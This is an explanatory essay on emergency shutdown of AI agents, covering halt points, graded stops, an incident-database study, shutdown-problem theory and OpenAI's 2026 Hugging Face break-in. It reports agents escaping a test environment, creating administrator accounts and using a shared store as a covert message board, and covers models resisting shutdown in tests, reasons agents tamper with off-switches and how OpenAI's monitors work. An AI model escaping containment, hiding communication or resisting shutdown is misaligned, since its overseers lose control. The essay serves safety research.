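# Emergency shutdown of AI systems, and impeachment as a model for it

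## What it takes to stop an AI system

An emergency shutdown mechanism, or kill switch, is the technical means and the authority to halt an AI system that is doing serious harm or is about to do it. Halting can mean anything from slowing the system down to switching it off. Two events in the summer of 2026 showed what a halt can look like. In June the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. In July, AI programs that its rival OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face's security team stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. The legal scholar Oren Perez observed in *The Law of Stop* (2026) that neither stop rested on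 a law made for stopping AI. The government used an export-control measure, and Hugging Face used its own defences.

Factories, railways and stock exchanges have emergency stops, and constitutions have procedures for taking power from an office-holder before the term ends, the best known being impeachment. How far any of these can serve as a model for AI depends on what there is to stop in an AI system and who can stop it.

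### The parts of a running system

A system such as a chatbot is built around model weights, the file of numbers that constitutes a trained model. Training, a long computation over large amounts of data, produces the file, and anyone with a copy can then run the model. Running it to produce outputs is called inference. A simple chatbot does little beyond this, taking in text and producing text. An agent is a program that uses a model to take actions over many steps, through tools such as browsers, accounts and code. The developer is the company that trains the model and usually runs it, and the deployer is the company that uses it in its own service or business.

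A furniture maker might have an AI agent buy its timber, hinges and glue. The agent's program runs on a server the furniture maker rents from a cloud company. Its model belongs to an AI developer and runs on that developer's servers. Every hour the program sends the model the current stock list, and the model returns text, such as a request to order 2,000 hinges from a certain supplier. The program reads the text, logs in to the supplier's website with the furniture maker's password, places the order and instructs the bank to pay. It then sends the result back to the model, which produces the next request.

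The split between model and program matters for stopping an AI system because a model's output has no effect until a program executes it. A model asked to send an email "emits a request and nothing more", as Perez puts it, and the program that holds the email account must do the sending. The same is true of output in which a model resists being switched off. The program is conventional software, and its owner can stop it by revoking its credentials (the passwords and digital keys that let it use a service), closing its account or cutting its connection. This is reassuring only as long as the program has no more access than its owner gave it, and in July OpenAI's agents reached systems that nobody had opened to them.

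### Six places to halt it

Axios reported in September 2026, in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, that no actual red button exists because very powerful AI systems run across multiple computers. Perez counts six places where someone can halt a running agent. Suppose the purchasing agent has started ordering the same hinges over and over at two in the morning.

The developer can refuse to generate any more output for the furniture maker's account. The program then receives no new requests from the model, but if the model has just returned a list of ten orders, the program can still place them.

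The deployer controls the agent's access to tools. The furniture maker can change its password for the supplier's website, or have the bank refuse the agent's payments. The model and the program both keep running, however, and the program may retry, use another tool or take another route. If it is shut out of the website, for example, it can email the supplier's sales desk. Some products therefore block the agent's credentials. MuleSoft, owned by the software company Salesforce, has developed an "Agent Kill Switch". According to Axios, it lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or an entire company account, and then blocks any credentials the agent needs.

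Either the furniture maker or the cloud company can stop the ordering loop by shutting down the agent's server. But the program is a file, so a person or an automatic process can start it again on a different machine. The model also stays available to everyone else who calls it.

The developer can also take the model's servers offline. This has a much wider effect than refusing one customer's account, because it stops the model for every customer whose requests those servers handle, including hospitals as well as furniture makers. Even then, the purchasing program would still be running on its own rented server, and its last payment instructions would already be on their way to the bank.

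The servers run on specialised chips, which the chip maker or a regulator controls. Withholding access to these chips would stop whatever they run. But today's export controls govern who may acquire the chips, not what the chips do afterwards, and no law yet requires chips to stop working unless their licence is renewed.

The remaining option is for the utility or the data centre to cut the electricity. This stops the machines in one place, along with all the unrelated work on them, but does not affect a program running in another building. It may also destroy or corrupt the logs that investigators would need to reconstruct what the agent did.

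Perez adds that the agents in the Hugging Face affair coordinated through a shared store of software components, which they were supposed to read but not modify. Closing that channel would have been another way to intervene.

This is difficult in practice because the sites belong to different firms. The furniture maker cannot switch off the model, and the developer cannot switch off the program. To stop the system cleanly, both of them, and probably the bank as well, must act in an order that leaves no transaction half finished. Perez surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found none that provides for a halt at several sites at once. None of those in force names the chips, the power supply or the servers on which a deployed agent runs. Even a stop at a single site does not always work. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six widely used frameworks for building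 agents and found that in all six, actions could still take effect after a pause, a cancellation or a timeout.

By the time anyone intervenes, the bank may have paid for 14,000 hinges, and halting the system at any of the six sites would not recover the money. A halt also doesn't undo messages sent, orders placed or records changed, even when the records are in the deployer's own systems. Reversing these actions is separate work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, assigns that work to whoever controls the environment in which the agent runs. It describes a technique from Google Cloud called the "undo stack", which bundles an agent's actions into chunks that an operator can reverse as a unit. This should work well inside the furniture maker's own database.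 It works less well for a payment, which the supplier may have to agree to return, and not at all for an email that somebody has read.

Perez would rather delay the effect than try to reverse it. For specified actions, the law could require a waiting period before an instruction becomes final, so that a transfer waits before settlement, a deletion stays recoverable and a message stays in a queue. The furniture maker would then have a few hours to notice the hinges. Because delay has drawbacks, the proposal covers only actions whose potential harm justifies it, with exceptions where waiting would be dangerous.

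### Degrees of stopping

Switching a system off is one of several things an operator can do to it. Casper and colleagues use the word interruptibility for the ability of human operators to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, by means that the agent cannot tamper with. They recommend graded measures over a plain choice between letting the agent run and killing it, and point to a "containment ladder" in IBM's AGENTSAFE framework. An operator on that ladder begins by limiting how often the agent may call its tools, goes on to isolate sensitive resources, and in critical cases activates a kill switch from which the agent cannot recover. Applied to the purchasing agent, the main measures look like this:

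| Measure | What happens to the purchasing agent | Can the operator reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Slowing | It may place one order an hour | Yes, at once |
| Restricting a capability | It may compare prices but not pay | Yes, by restoring the permission |
| Suspending | It stops, and its current state stays on file | Yes, from the saved point |
| Shutting down | The program ends, or the developer stops running the model | Yes, while copies of the program and the weights exist; unsaved work is lost |
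| Deleting | The operator erases the program and its memory, or the developer erases the weights | No, unless a copy survives somewhere |

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines a pause as an interruption that captures the agent's state and lasts until a specified condition resolves, after which the agent continues from where it stopped. The pause can also have a time limit, and when it expires the agent resumes even if the condition has not been resolved. That is sensible for a routine check, but in an emergency it means the agent goes back to work if nobody reaches a decision. Whoever designs the pause has to choose whether the agent resumes or stays stopped when the time runs out.

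Shutting down an AI system differs from deleting it in that the weights survive. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that two members of the US House of Representatives introduced in July 2026, would require that the weights and the system's operating data be preserved after a stop, which would keep a restart possible and the evidence intact. Deletion is final only if the developer controls every copy of the weights. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and erasing the original does not affect the copies on other people's machines.

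A reversible measure can still be expensive. If the furniture maker suspends its agent for a week and nobody takes over the buying, the production line runs out of glue. This is one reason to match the measure to the evidence. Suspicion is enough for an operator to slow an agent down, but the operator should have much stronger evidence before erasing anything.

Casper and colleagues divide responsibility for all this between developers and deployers. Developers of agents should build shutdown mechanisms that operate outside the agent's own reasoning, so that no output of the model can disable them. Deployers should decide how serious an anomaly must be before they intervene. Outsiders cannot easily establish how many companies do either. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), which documents 30 agent products under 45 headings each, found no public information for 227 of the 1,350 entries. The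 gaps were most common under safety and evaluation, and under the agents' interaction with other systems.

### What any shutdown has to settle

Perez argues that a switch is a technical artefact, while stopping is a legal and institutional practice with four elements. Technical affordances are what can actually be interrupted, at which site, how quickly and with what collateral harm. Interruption authority covers who may stop what, and over whose objection. Epistemic triggers are the evidence sufficient to justify a stop. Epistemic standing concerns whose knowledge counts when people initiate, confirm or contest a stop.

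In plainer terms, and including two matters that Perez treats under other headings, five questions apply to any case. What can be halted? Who may order it? What evidence is required, and from whom (the trigger)? How far does the order reach (its scope)? What must the operator show, and to whom, before the system may run again (the resumption conditions)?

The furniture maker would struggle with most of them. At two in the morning, the supplier's night clerk sees the same order arrive for the seventh time but has no authority over the agent. The furniture maker's finance director, who does have that authority, is asleep. The developer's engineers could refuse the account within seconds, but they see only text about hinges that looks much like any other customer's. Perez considers this division the central problem with agents: the actor with the legal authority may lack the technical capacity,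 the actor best placed to recognise the danger may have neither, and the one that profits from continued operation may have no incentive to stop it.

Evidence is also hard to judge because individual actions can look harmless. One or two orders for hinges are no cause for alarm, but agents in realistic tests tend to go wrong through a series of small, sensible-looking steps, so a useful trigger has to detect the pattern. A monitor can do this, at least in tests. Perez cites *SafetyDrift* (2026), in which Dhodapkar and Pishori built one that detected 94.7 per cent of violations, on average 3.7 steps in advance.

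An agent that obeys stop commands from anyone is no safer than one that ignores them all. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira et al., 2026) documents a case in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over administrator rights at the request of a stranger who had only adopted the owner's display name. Stop commands therefore have to be authenticated outside the agent.

For the furniture maker, a shutdown order could cover hinge purchases, all purchases, the company's whole account with the developer, or the model itself for every customer. The Anthropic case shows that an order can easily affect more than intended when the technical means are too coarse. Existing rules help least with resumption. Perez found no instrument that specifies who may authorise a return to service, or on what evidence.

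### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Perez also examined what happens in practice, using the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported AI harms and near harms maintained by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative. The May 2026 snapshot held 1,480 incidents from 2003 to 2026. Perez used 80 to develop a coding scheme and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, apply it to the remaining 1,400. Both models received the same summary and up to eight reports per incident, and neither had access to the other's answers. For each incident, they recorded whether AI was central to the harm, what, if anything, stopped the system, and whether a stop would have been feasible. Where a stop was possible in principle but did not exist, Perez also recorded whether the technology or the legal authority was missing. Perez resolved disagreements between the models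 partly by personal judgment and partly by fixed rules.

AI was incidental in 187 incidents, which left 1,213. In 972 of them, about 80 per cent, nothing stopped the system: it kept running, or the harm ran its course. The system was stopped in the other 241. Companies and other private bodies voluntarily halted systems in 76 cases, as Microsoft did in 2016 when it took its chatbot Tay offline within a day of the first racist posts. Agencies and governments ordered 58 stops and courts ordered 41. Platforms and cloud providers cut off the system in 34 cases. Only 32 stops came from a technical cutoff inside the system, which is what most people would picture on hearing "kill switch".

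What counts as a stop is not always obvious. The 241 stops include Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests in 2018, after one of its cars struck and killed a pedestrian in Arizona. They exclude a Silicon Valley shopping mall's decision to dock its security robots within days of one colliding with a small child, because the coding rules do not count a withdrawal after a completed harm. The same rule seems to exclude Uber's suspension, which also followed a completed harm.

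None of the study's 1,213 incidents was classified as impossible to stop, even in principle. Of the 972 that were not stopped, 340 had an available stop that someone could have used but did not. In the other 632, a stop was possible but absent, because legal or institutional authority was missing in 506 and technology in 126. Perez illustrates the lack of authority with COMPAS, an algorithm that American courts used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend. Critics documented its inaccuracy and racial skew for years, but no institution existed to review or suspend it. Perez illustrates the lack of technology with a Tesla that drove under a white lorry in 2016, killing the Tesla's driver, because the car's cameras did not distinguish the lorry from a bright sky.

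The figure of 80 per cent for incidents without a stop looks fairly robust within the database. Before disagreements were resolved, the two models agreed on what, if anything, had stopped the system in 80 per cent of incidents, and among the 677 incidents that they coded identically throughout, the share without a stop was 82.6 per cent. Agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds, though, because some of it would occur by chance. Cohen's kappa, which discounts chance agreement (1 is perfect, 0 no better than chance), was 0.46 on this question, although Perez notes that kappa runs low when most cases fall into one category. On feasibility, the models agreed in only 60 per cent of incidents, with a kappa of 0.32. Perez also rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which the models had agreed and changed the coding in five. The coding scheme was fixed in advance, but Perez deposited it in a public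 registry only after both models had finished and after reviewing their disagreements on 200 incidents.

The split of 506 legal gaps to 126 technical ones is less secure, because it depends on a rule about deepfakes. Perez instructed the models to code harms from AI-generated content that spreads through platforms as legal gaps, reasoning that the main thing missing was a duty to take the content down. Yet the coding scheme also records that reliable screening of such content in advance is not technically feasible, and Perez concedes that another reader might call many of these cases technical. The sensitivity test in the study's supplement recodes only the 78 cases in which the rule settled a disagreement, which lowers the legal share from 80 per cent to 68. But the rule appears in both models' reasons for 249 of the 506 legal gaps. Counting all of those as technical would reverse the result,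 leaving 257 legal gaps and 375 technical ones. This is an outer bound, since some of the 249 would no doubt have been coded as legal without the rule. Still, the claim that law is the main thing missing depends heavily on whether one sees the gap in deepfake cases as legal or technical.

Reporting bias affects everything in the study. The database holds only reported incidents, and a stop that averted harm is less likely to make the news than harm that occurred. Nobody knows what share of all AI incidents the database captures, so the 80 per cent figure can't be generalised to AI systems at large.

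Agents, meaning systems that acted over several steps with little supervision, were stopped in 32 per cent of incidents, against 18 per cent for systems without such autonomy. In 30 of the 35 agentic incidents where a stop was possible but absent, the gap was technical, so people usually had the authority to halt the system but lacked the means. Perez presents this breakdown as exploratory, and the numbers are small. Of the 30 technical gaps, 15 involved vehicles, eight involved robots, and six involved software agents. Only two of the 1,213 incidents involved a system resisting interruption: a robotaxi that pulled away from a police officer, and a chatbot that kept returning to a political theme after its operators first tried to correct it. The catalogue mostly records deepfakes, defamation, biased classification and misinformation, so the owner of a purchasing agent can learn very little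 from it.

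## Whether a capable system would let itself be switched off

Resistance to being stopped was rare in the incidents that Perez studied, but many AI systems, such as deepfake generators, have no means of resisting. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, uses MuZero, a game-playing AI from Google DeepMind, as an example of a system that is easy to stop. MuZero has no information about its off-switch and no means of interfering with it, so whether it stops depends only on what people want. With an agent that can run code, send messages and copy files to other servers, the outcome may also depend on what the agent is trying to achieve. Words such as "trying" and "preferring" here mean only that the agent acts as if it had a goal, whatever is or isn't going on inside it.

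### Why almost any goal is a reason to keep running

Suppose the furniture maker's purchasing agent has the goal of keeping the hinge bins full until Christmas. If the owner shuts it down in November, the bins may run empty. An agent that always picks the action that best serves its goal therefore has a reason to make a shutdown less likely, even if it has no survival instinct. The same reasoning applies to almost any goal that takes time to achieve, which is why the computer scientist Stuart Russell remarked that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Researchers call this instrumental convergence, meaning that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on.

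Thorstad (2026) points out in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that an agent can have a reason to resist shutdown without being likely to resist. It may have several goals, and one of them may be to respect people's wishes, which conflicts with staying on against orders. Its behavior then depends on what its goals are and how much weight each carries, and the coffee argument specifies neither.

Some researchers have tried to close this gap by counting goals. Krakovna and Kramár (2023) assumed that training is equally likely to produce any goal that would have led to the best possible performance in training. They constructed unfamiliar situations in which most of those goals favour staying on. Thorstad finds the assumption implausible because models carry over what they have learned. For example, a model that would not steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino snake, even if it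 has never come across one. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) raises a related objection to an earlier theorem by Turner and colleagues, arguing that we can infer little about how a particular agent will behave from what most conceivable goals would favour.

### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked what would give a machine a positive reason to leave its off-switch alone. Their model has one robot and one human. The robot's only goal is to serve the human's interests, but it is unsure what those are. It moves first and can act at once, bypassing the human, switch itself off, or defer by announcing the action and waiting while the human either allows the action or switches the robot off.

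Let U be the value of the action to the human. Acting is worth E[U], the average of U over everything the robot considers possible, and switching off is worth 0. If the human knows U, allows the action when U is positive and blocks it otherwise, deferring to the human is worth E[max(U, 0)], because a blocked action is worth 0. This is never less than the value of acting or of switching off.

Suppose the purchasing agent is considering a bulk order of oak. It puts a probability of 0.6 on the order being worth +10 to the furniture maker and 0.4 on its being worth −20. Placing the order has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and switching itself off has a value of 0. The agent does best by asking the owner, which has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the owner approves the order if it is good and blocks it if it is bad.

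Owners make mistakes, however. Suppose this one blocks a good order with probability e and approves a bad one with the same probability. Deferring now yields 6 × (1 − e) − 8 × e, or 6 − 14e. That is still the best option unless the owner is wrong more than about 43 per cent of the time, in which case the agent should switch itself off.

A more confident agent tolerates far less error. If it puts the probability of a good order at 0.95, acting yields 8.5 and deferring yields 9.5 − 10.5e. Deferring is then better only if e is below about 0.095.

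| Agent's probability that the order is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to an owner who never errs | Deferring is best if the owner's error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | −2 | 6 | 0.43 |
| 0.95 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 0.095 |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 0.02 |
| 1.00 | 10 | 10 | No error rate; at zero, acting and deferring tie |

So a confident agent has less reason to defer. It relies on its own probabilities, so it will bypass its owner just as readily when it is wrong, which is when the owner most needs the switch.

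Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled a slightly different human, who errs mostly when little is at stake, and found the same trade-off between the robot's uncertainty and the human's reliability. They don't think a robot should always defer. A self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, for example, should not give the toddler an off-switch. Their result depends on the robot treating the human's decision as information about U. If the robot treats the switch as something triggered at random, deferring never beats the better of the other two options.

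Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, rebuilt the game with machine-learning models that had to infer a person's preferences from 30 noisy choices. In 1,000 simulations, a model that kept only its single best estimate of those preferences, as standard neural networks usually do, never deferred.

Even a system that tracks its uncertainty may not defer reliably to a human if the two know different things. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) analyses that case and finds that giving the human or the AI more information can make the AI more likely or less likely to defer.

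### The shutdown problem

The robot's only goal in the off-switch game is to serve the human. Thornley doubts that developers can count on building such a system, and considers agents whose goals may differ from ours. The shutdown problem is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, does not try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley proves three theorems about why this is hard.

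The first connects an agent's preferences to what it does about the button. It assumes that the agent thinks at least one step ahead, has consistent preferences, and would rather have a higher chance of an outcome it prefers. It also assumes that the agent cares only about results, not about whether it tampered with the button along the way. Such an agent will try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers the outcome in which the button stays unpressed, and will try to get it pressed if it prefers the other outcome.

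An agent with no preference either way would leave the button alone, but the second theorem suggests that a useful agent will seldom be neutral. Thornley assumes that the agent can compare any two outcomes, either ranking one above the other or treating them as exactly equal. Imagine an agent that can discover between zero and five facts in either a short run or a long run. To be useful, it must prefer more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. Suppose it is indifferent between a short run with three facts and a long run with four. Then it must prefer a long run with five facts to that short run, and that short run to a long run with three. Of the 36 pairings of a short run with a long one, it can be indifferent about at most six. In the other 30 or more, it has a preference about how long it runs, and therefore a reason to interfere with the button.

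According to the third theorem, an agent that is willing to give up something now for more later will sometimes tamper even when tampering takes considerable time and effort. If the fact-finder would rather discover 101 facts in the next period than 50 in this one, it will also give up the 50 to prevent a shutdown and get the 101. The more patient the agent, the more it will sacrifice. Since patience is also much of what makes an agent useful, developers face a trade-off between usefulness and control.

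Training the agent to dislike tampering with the button would break an assumption of the first theorem, but Thornley thinks this can be only part of a solution. An agent can block the button, hide its behaviour, mislead or threaten the person in charge, recruit other agents or build a decoy button. Nobody can currently tell whether an agent trained against each of these has acquired a general aversion to tampering or only an aversion to these particular forms. The aversion may also be too weak to stop the agent from tampering when it gets an unusually good opportunity in real use.

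Thorstad replies that the first theorem leaves out the effect of an order. A dog may prefer eating something disgusting to leaving it alone, but prefer to drop it once its owner tells it to. An AI agent's preferences could likewise depend on whether it has been told to shut down. A request to shut down is also evidence that continuing may do harm, so an agent that cares at all about that harm has a reason to comply.

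Thorstad's objection is fair against the claim that agents would be hard to stop even when they were about to cause an existential catastrophe. It is less reassuring about ordinary emergencies. The furniture maker has only a suspicion about hinges, and an agent that is sure of its stock figures may treat the order to stop as the owner's mistake.

Another approach drops the assumption that the agent can compare every pair of outcomes. Building on Thornley's work, Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained agents in simple grid games to have preferences only between runs of the same length. The agents learned to collect coins efficiently within a run of any given length and to choose the length almost at random. Thorstad objects that such an agent would keep choosing at random between a short run and a long one even if the long one would bring in a thousand times as many coins, although people often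 want a system to keep working because there is more to gain.

### What a system learns from interruptions

Thornley's theorems describe an agent that has finished training. If operators interrupt a system while it is still learning, it learns from the interruptions too. In reinforcement learning, a system improves by trial and error, guided by numerical rewards. Suppose a warehouse robot earns a reward for each box it moves, and its operator halts it whenever it goes near the loading bay. The halts reduce its reward, so it may learn to avoid the loading bay or to disable the button that halts it. If the halts increased its reward, it might learn to provoke them.

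In 2016 Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford formally defined a safely interruptible agent, roughly one that learns neither to prevent interruptions nor to seek them. MIRI's *new paper safely interruptible agents* (2016), a notice from a research institute concerned with AI risk, summarises their finding that some learning methods already have this property and others need only a small change. Q-learning has it because it values each action on the assumption that the best available action will come next, so a halt that an operator imposes afterwards does not count against the original choice. Sarsa, a closely related method, uses the action that actually came next, so the halt affects its values unless the designer modifies the method.

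Newspapers reported this work as Google's "big red button". *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), which takes up the problem for several systems learning together, calls that description misleading, because installing a kill switch is easy and the hard part is keeping an agent from learning to avoid it. Even a complete solution would cover only what an agent learns from past interruptions. A system that has never been interrupted may still work out, if it can plan, that a shutdown would end its task.

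### Why the stop command needs absolute priority

Benavoli and colleagues show why no ordinary reward for obedience is large enough to ensure that a system lets itself be switched off. Suppose the purchasing agent gets 10 points for every completed order and a bonus of 1,000 for obeying a command to stop. It earns more by obeying when 50 orders are outstanding, but with 101 outstanding it can earn 1,010 points by evading the command. However large the designer makes the bonus, a long enough list of tasks will be worth more.

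Making the bonus infinite creates a different problem. Infinity plus 10 is no larger than infinity plus 5, so the agent would be obedient but useless, because it could no longer rank a good order above a poor one.

The proposed solution ranks the two considerations, much as a dictionary sorts words by the first letter and looks at the second only when the first letters match. The agent first compares its options by whether they comply with the human's instruction about shutdown, and compares their value for the task only when they are equal in that respect. No number of hinges can then outweigh a command to stop. Under the same rule, an agent that nobody has told to stop may not switch itself off.

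Benavoli and colleagues argue that absolute priority suits a stop command better than it suits most moral rules. Driving always carries some risk of killing someone, so a robot with an absolute rule against killing might refuse to fetch coffee by car. "Shut down when told" is clearer, and people can, and must, plan for its consequences. For example, a pilot has to be ready to take over when the autopilot switches off, or the aircraft needs another way of reaching a safe state.

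The proposal describes how an agent should rank its options, but developers still need a way to build an agent that ranks them that way. Benavoli and colleagues expect that systems would have trouble learning the ranking from examples of human choices, so they recommend building it in. They leave the method for doing so to future work.

### A system that seeks its own shutdown

Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, proposes giving an AI the primary goal of being shut down and the secondary goal of doing useful work, which it pursues if it can't achieve the first. This deliberately breaks Thornley's requirement that an agent should not try to cause its own shutdown. The hope is that a system of ordinary ability can't reach the off-switch and does the work instead, while a dangerously capable one reaches it and shuts down, as a safety valve opens when the pressure gets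 too high.

Conitzer imagines the AI inside two nested sandboxes, or closed computing environments. The outer one is as strong as the developers can make it. The inner one is deliberately weaker, and just outside it is a simple, fast shutdown button. Any ability that would worry the developers should be enough to get the AI out of the inner sandbox. If they fear that the AI could gain unrestricted access to the web, they set up a public website that triggers a shutdown as soon as the AI visits it, and they tell the AI about it. If they fear that it could manipulate people, they can provide puzzles about what other people are thinking. These puzzles are easier than manipulation, and solving them opens the inner sandbox.

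The system could shut itself down destructively, in the extreme case by blowing up the world, or first create other AI systems to make sure that it stays off. It might also delay while it rearranges the world to make its plan more reliable. Developers can ask it to shut down quickly and gracefully, but they then have to specify exactly what that means. A language model may also have other instructions, and one trained to complete every objective might put off the shutdown until it has carried them out.

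If an AI takes a long time to find the way out, people could come to depend on it, perhaps for their survival, before it solves the last puzzle and stops. Conitzer therefore prefers puzzles that a system solves either at once or never. The AI may also waste effort trying to escape in the meantime, although Conitzer thinks developers can set up its incentives so that it soon does better by giving up and working.

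The people running the system are another weak point. If it shuts itself down, they may strengthen the inner sandbox and switch it on again, and competition may push them to do so repeatedly. Approaches in which humans decide when to stop have a similar weakness, since the humans must judge the danger correctly and be willing to give up the system's benefits.

Conitzer sets out four assumptions under which developers would never create a dangerous AI. First, for any dangerous set of abilities, there must be a weaker set below it that is enough to escape the inner sandbox. Second, developers must test a system that falls between the two before they build anything stronger, which rules out sudden large jumps in ability. Third, that system must escape and press the button immediately. Fourth, the developers must then stop building stronger systems. Conitzer calls these assumptions "rather strong"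 and offers the valve as an addition to other safety methods. It has some appeal in that role, because one unexpected shutdown could warn developers who had failed to foresee a different danger. It cannot serve as the emergency stop, because it responds to a system's abilities, and a system of modest ability can do serious harm.

### A stop that does not need the system's cooperation

Some frontier models have resisted shutdown in tests, but the tests are weak evidence of how often this would happen outside them. Perez notes that the scenarios are stylised, that the models often suspect they are being tested, and that resistance was much rarer in realistic situations than in those researchers had built to provoke it. Thorstad adds that clearer instructions stopped the resistance in some cases.

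The design of an emergency stop has to account for even the possibility that a system would resist it. People use an emergency stop when something has already gone wrong, and the fault may lie in the training that was supposed to make the system obey. An agent that has misunderstood its task may also have misunderstood its duty to stop. Strengthening the instruction to stop doesn't solve this, because the agent may still weigh it against other considerations.

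Perez concludes that a stop must rely on controls that the agent cannot alter, disable or circumvent, together with limits on what it may do. The furniture maker's bank, for example, can refuse payments above a certain sum, whatever the agent's reasons for making them. A chip that stops working when its licence lapses would be a similar control in hardware. Such controls also work against failures that don't involve resistance, such as a program stuck in a loop.

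External controls can fail too, as they did in the Hugging Face break-in. Thornley's third theorem is a reason to expect a patient agent to put effort into looking for gaps, so it is still worth training systems to be less inclined to look. But an external stop is meant to put a capable agent in MuZero's position, where its goals don't affect whether it stops. Whether this works depends on what the agent's owner gives it access to. If the purchasing agent has the administrator's password for the server it runs on, it can restore its own access after a shutdown order, and the furniture maker again has to rely on its cooperation.

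## OpenAI's shutdown procedure after the Hugging Face break-in

Even when a stop doesn't need the agent's cooperation, someone has to use it, usually the company running the system. In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can break into software, on agents that were supposed to work in isolation from one another. About 1,200 of them exchanged messages through a shared store of software components, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, as Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of AI. Roughly 95 per cent of the attacking agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its public models.

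### Who stopped what in July

The dates below come mainly from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

| Date (2026) | What people noticed | What they stopped | What kept running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet | Nothing that OpenAI has reported | Training and tests |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged odd network activity, and responders traced it to ExploitGym | Nothing | The test |
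| 5 July | An alert followed the collapse of the software store | The store, for a rebuild, and some tests | Tests resumed on 7 July |
| 13 July | Hugging Face found an intruder | The agents' access to Hugging Face | Agents on OpenAI's servers |
| 19–20 July | An alert led OpenAI to its own agents | ExploitGym | The research model, in other work |
| 23–25 July | OpenAI was still tracing the model's uses | All training and inference with the research model | One little-used version, until 29 July |

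OpenAI's staff noticed the trouble early and could have stopped it. On 27 June the responders found that agents in the test were using the store as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run could continue. When the agents' traffic brought the store down a week later, the leaders handling the outage did not know about the board. Their team rebuilt the store, which happened to erase the messages. The tests then resumed, and by 8 July the agents had a new board.

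The largest interruption of the attack came at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, when many of the agents stopped at once, including those that had done most to coordinate the others. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably ended their runs, but they do not know what it was. OpenAI had not yet discovered the attack, so nobody there can have meant this as an emergency stop, and it may have been an accident.

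Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July, two days after they first ran commands on its servers, and announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. They contacted Hugging Face again and learned that it had already replaced two of the credentials during its own investigation. OpenAI had traced the attack to its own agents four days after the public announcement and nine days after the first command.

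Hugging Face was faster even though it knew nothing about the model, but it could only protect its own systems. In the following week, agents broke into OpenAI's research infrastructure, and on 19 July they gained administrator control of a cluster of its computers. This activity set off the alert that finally led to a halt. In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created and disabled 311 locations used for messages. It took them until 29 July to find every place where the research model was running.

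### The 30-minute rule

Greg Casar, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, wrote to OpenAI on 10 August with questions about the incident. OpenAI replied in a letter that Casar (2026) dates to 31 August. It told Casar and Doris Matsui, a fellow Democrat, that its engineers were developing "automated shutdown capabilities", according to Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026). In the letter, OpenAI also referred them to its published accounts, which explain how the procedure currently works.

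Detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each token (a word or part of a word). According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), they pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which check the agent's actions and any written reasoning (its chain of thought) for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system finding something of concern.

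If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages safety, security and research staff at any hour, and they then have 30 minutes to check the alert. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish conclusively that the alert is false. The two periods run one after the other, so an agent may keep working for an hour after the monitor first flags it, even if everyone meets the targets.

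Under the new rule, responders who are unsure should stop a test unless somebody shows that the alert is false. In June they let the test run because nobody had shown that a stop was necessary. The June alert was genuine, so it should have led to a pause under the new rule, provided the system had classed it as severe enough to page anyone.

OpenAI has not finished its shutdown procedure. It is building a system that pages people and automatically ends a test if they don't respond within a short time, and tools to halt every test of a given kind across the company. OpenAI's stated end goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues" (*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026). The company also promises clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. After the incident, OpenAI reviewed suspended work case by case and let it resume only with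 tighter limits on network access and closer monitoring.

The monitoring is mandatory when a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or tests. It also covers all other work with tools by Astra, OpenAI's next major model. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring takes roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitors.

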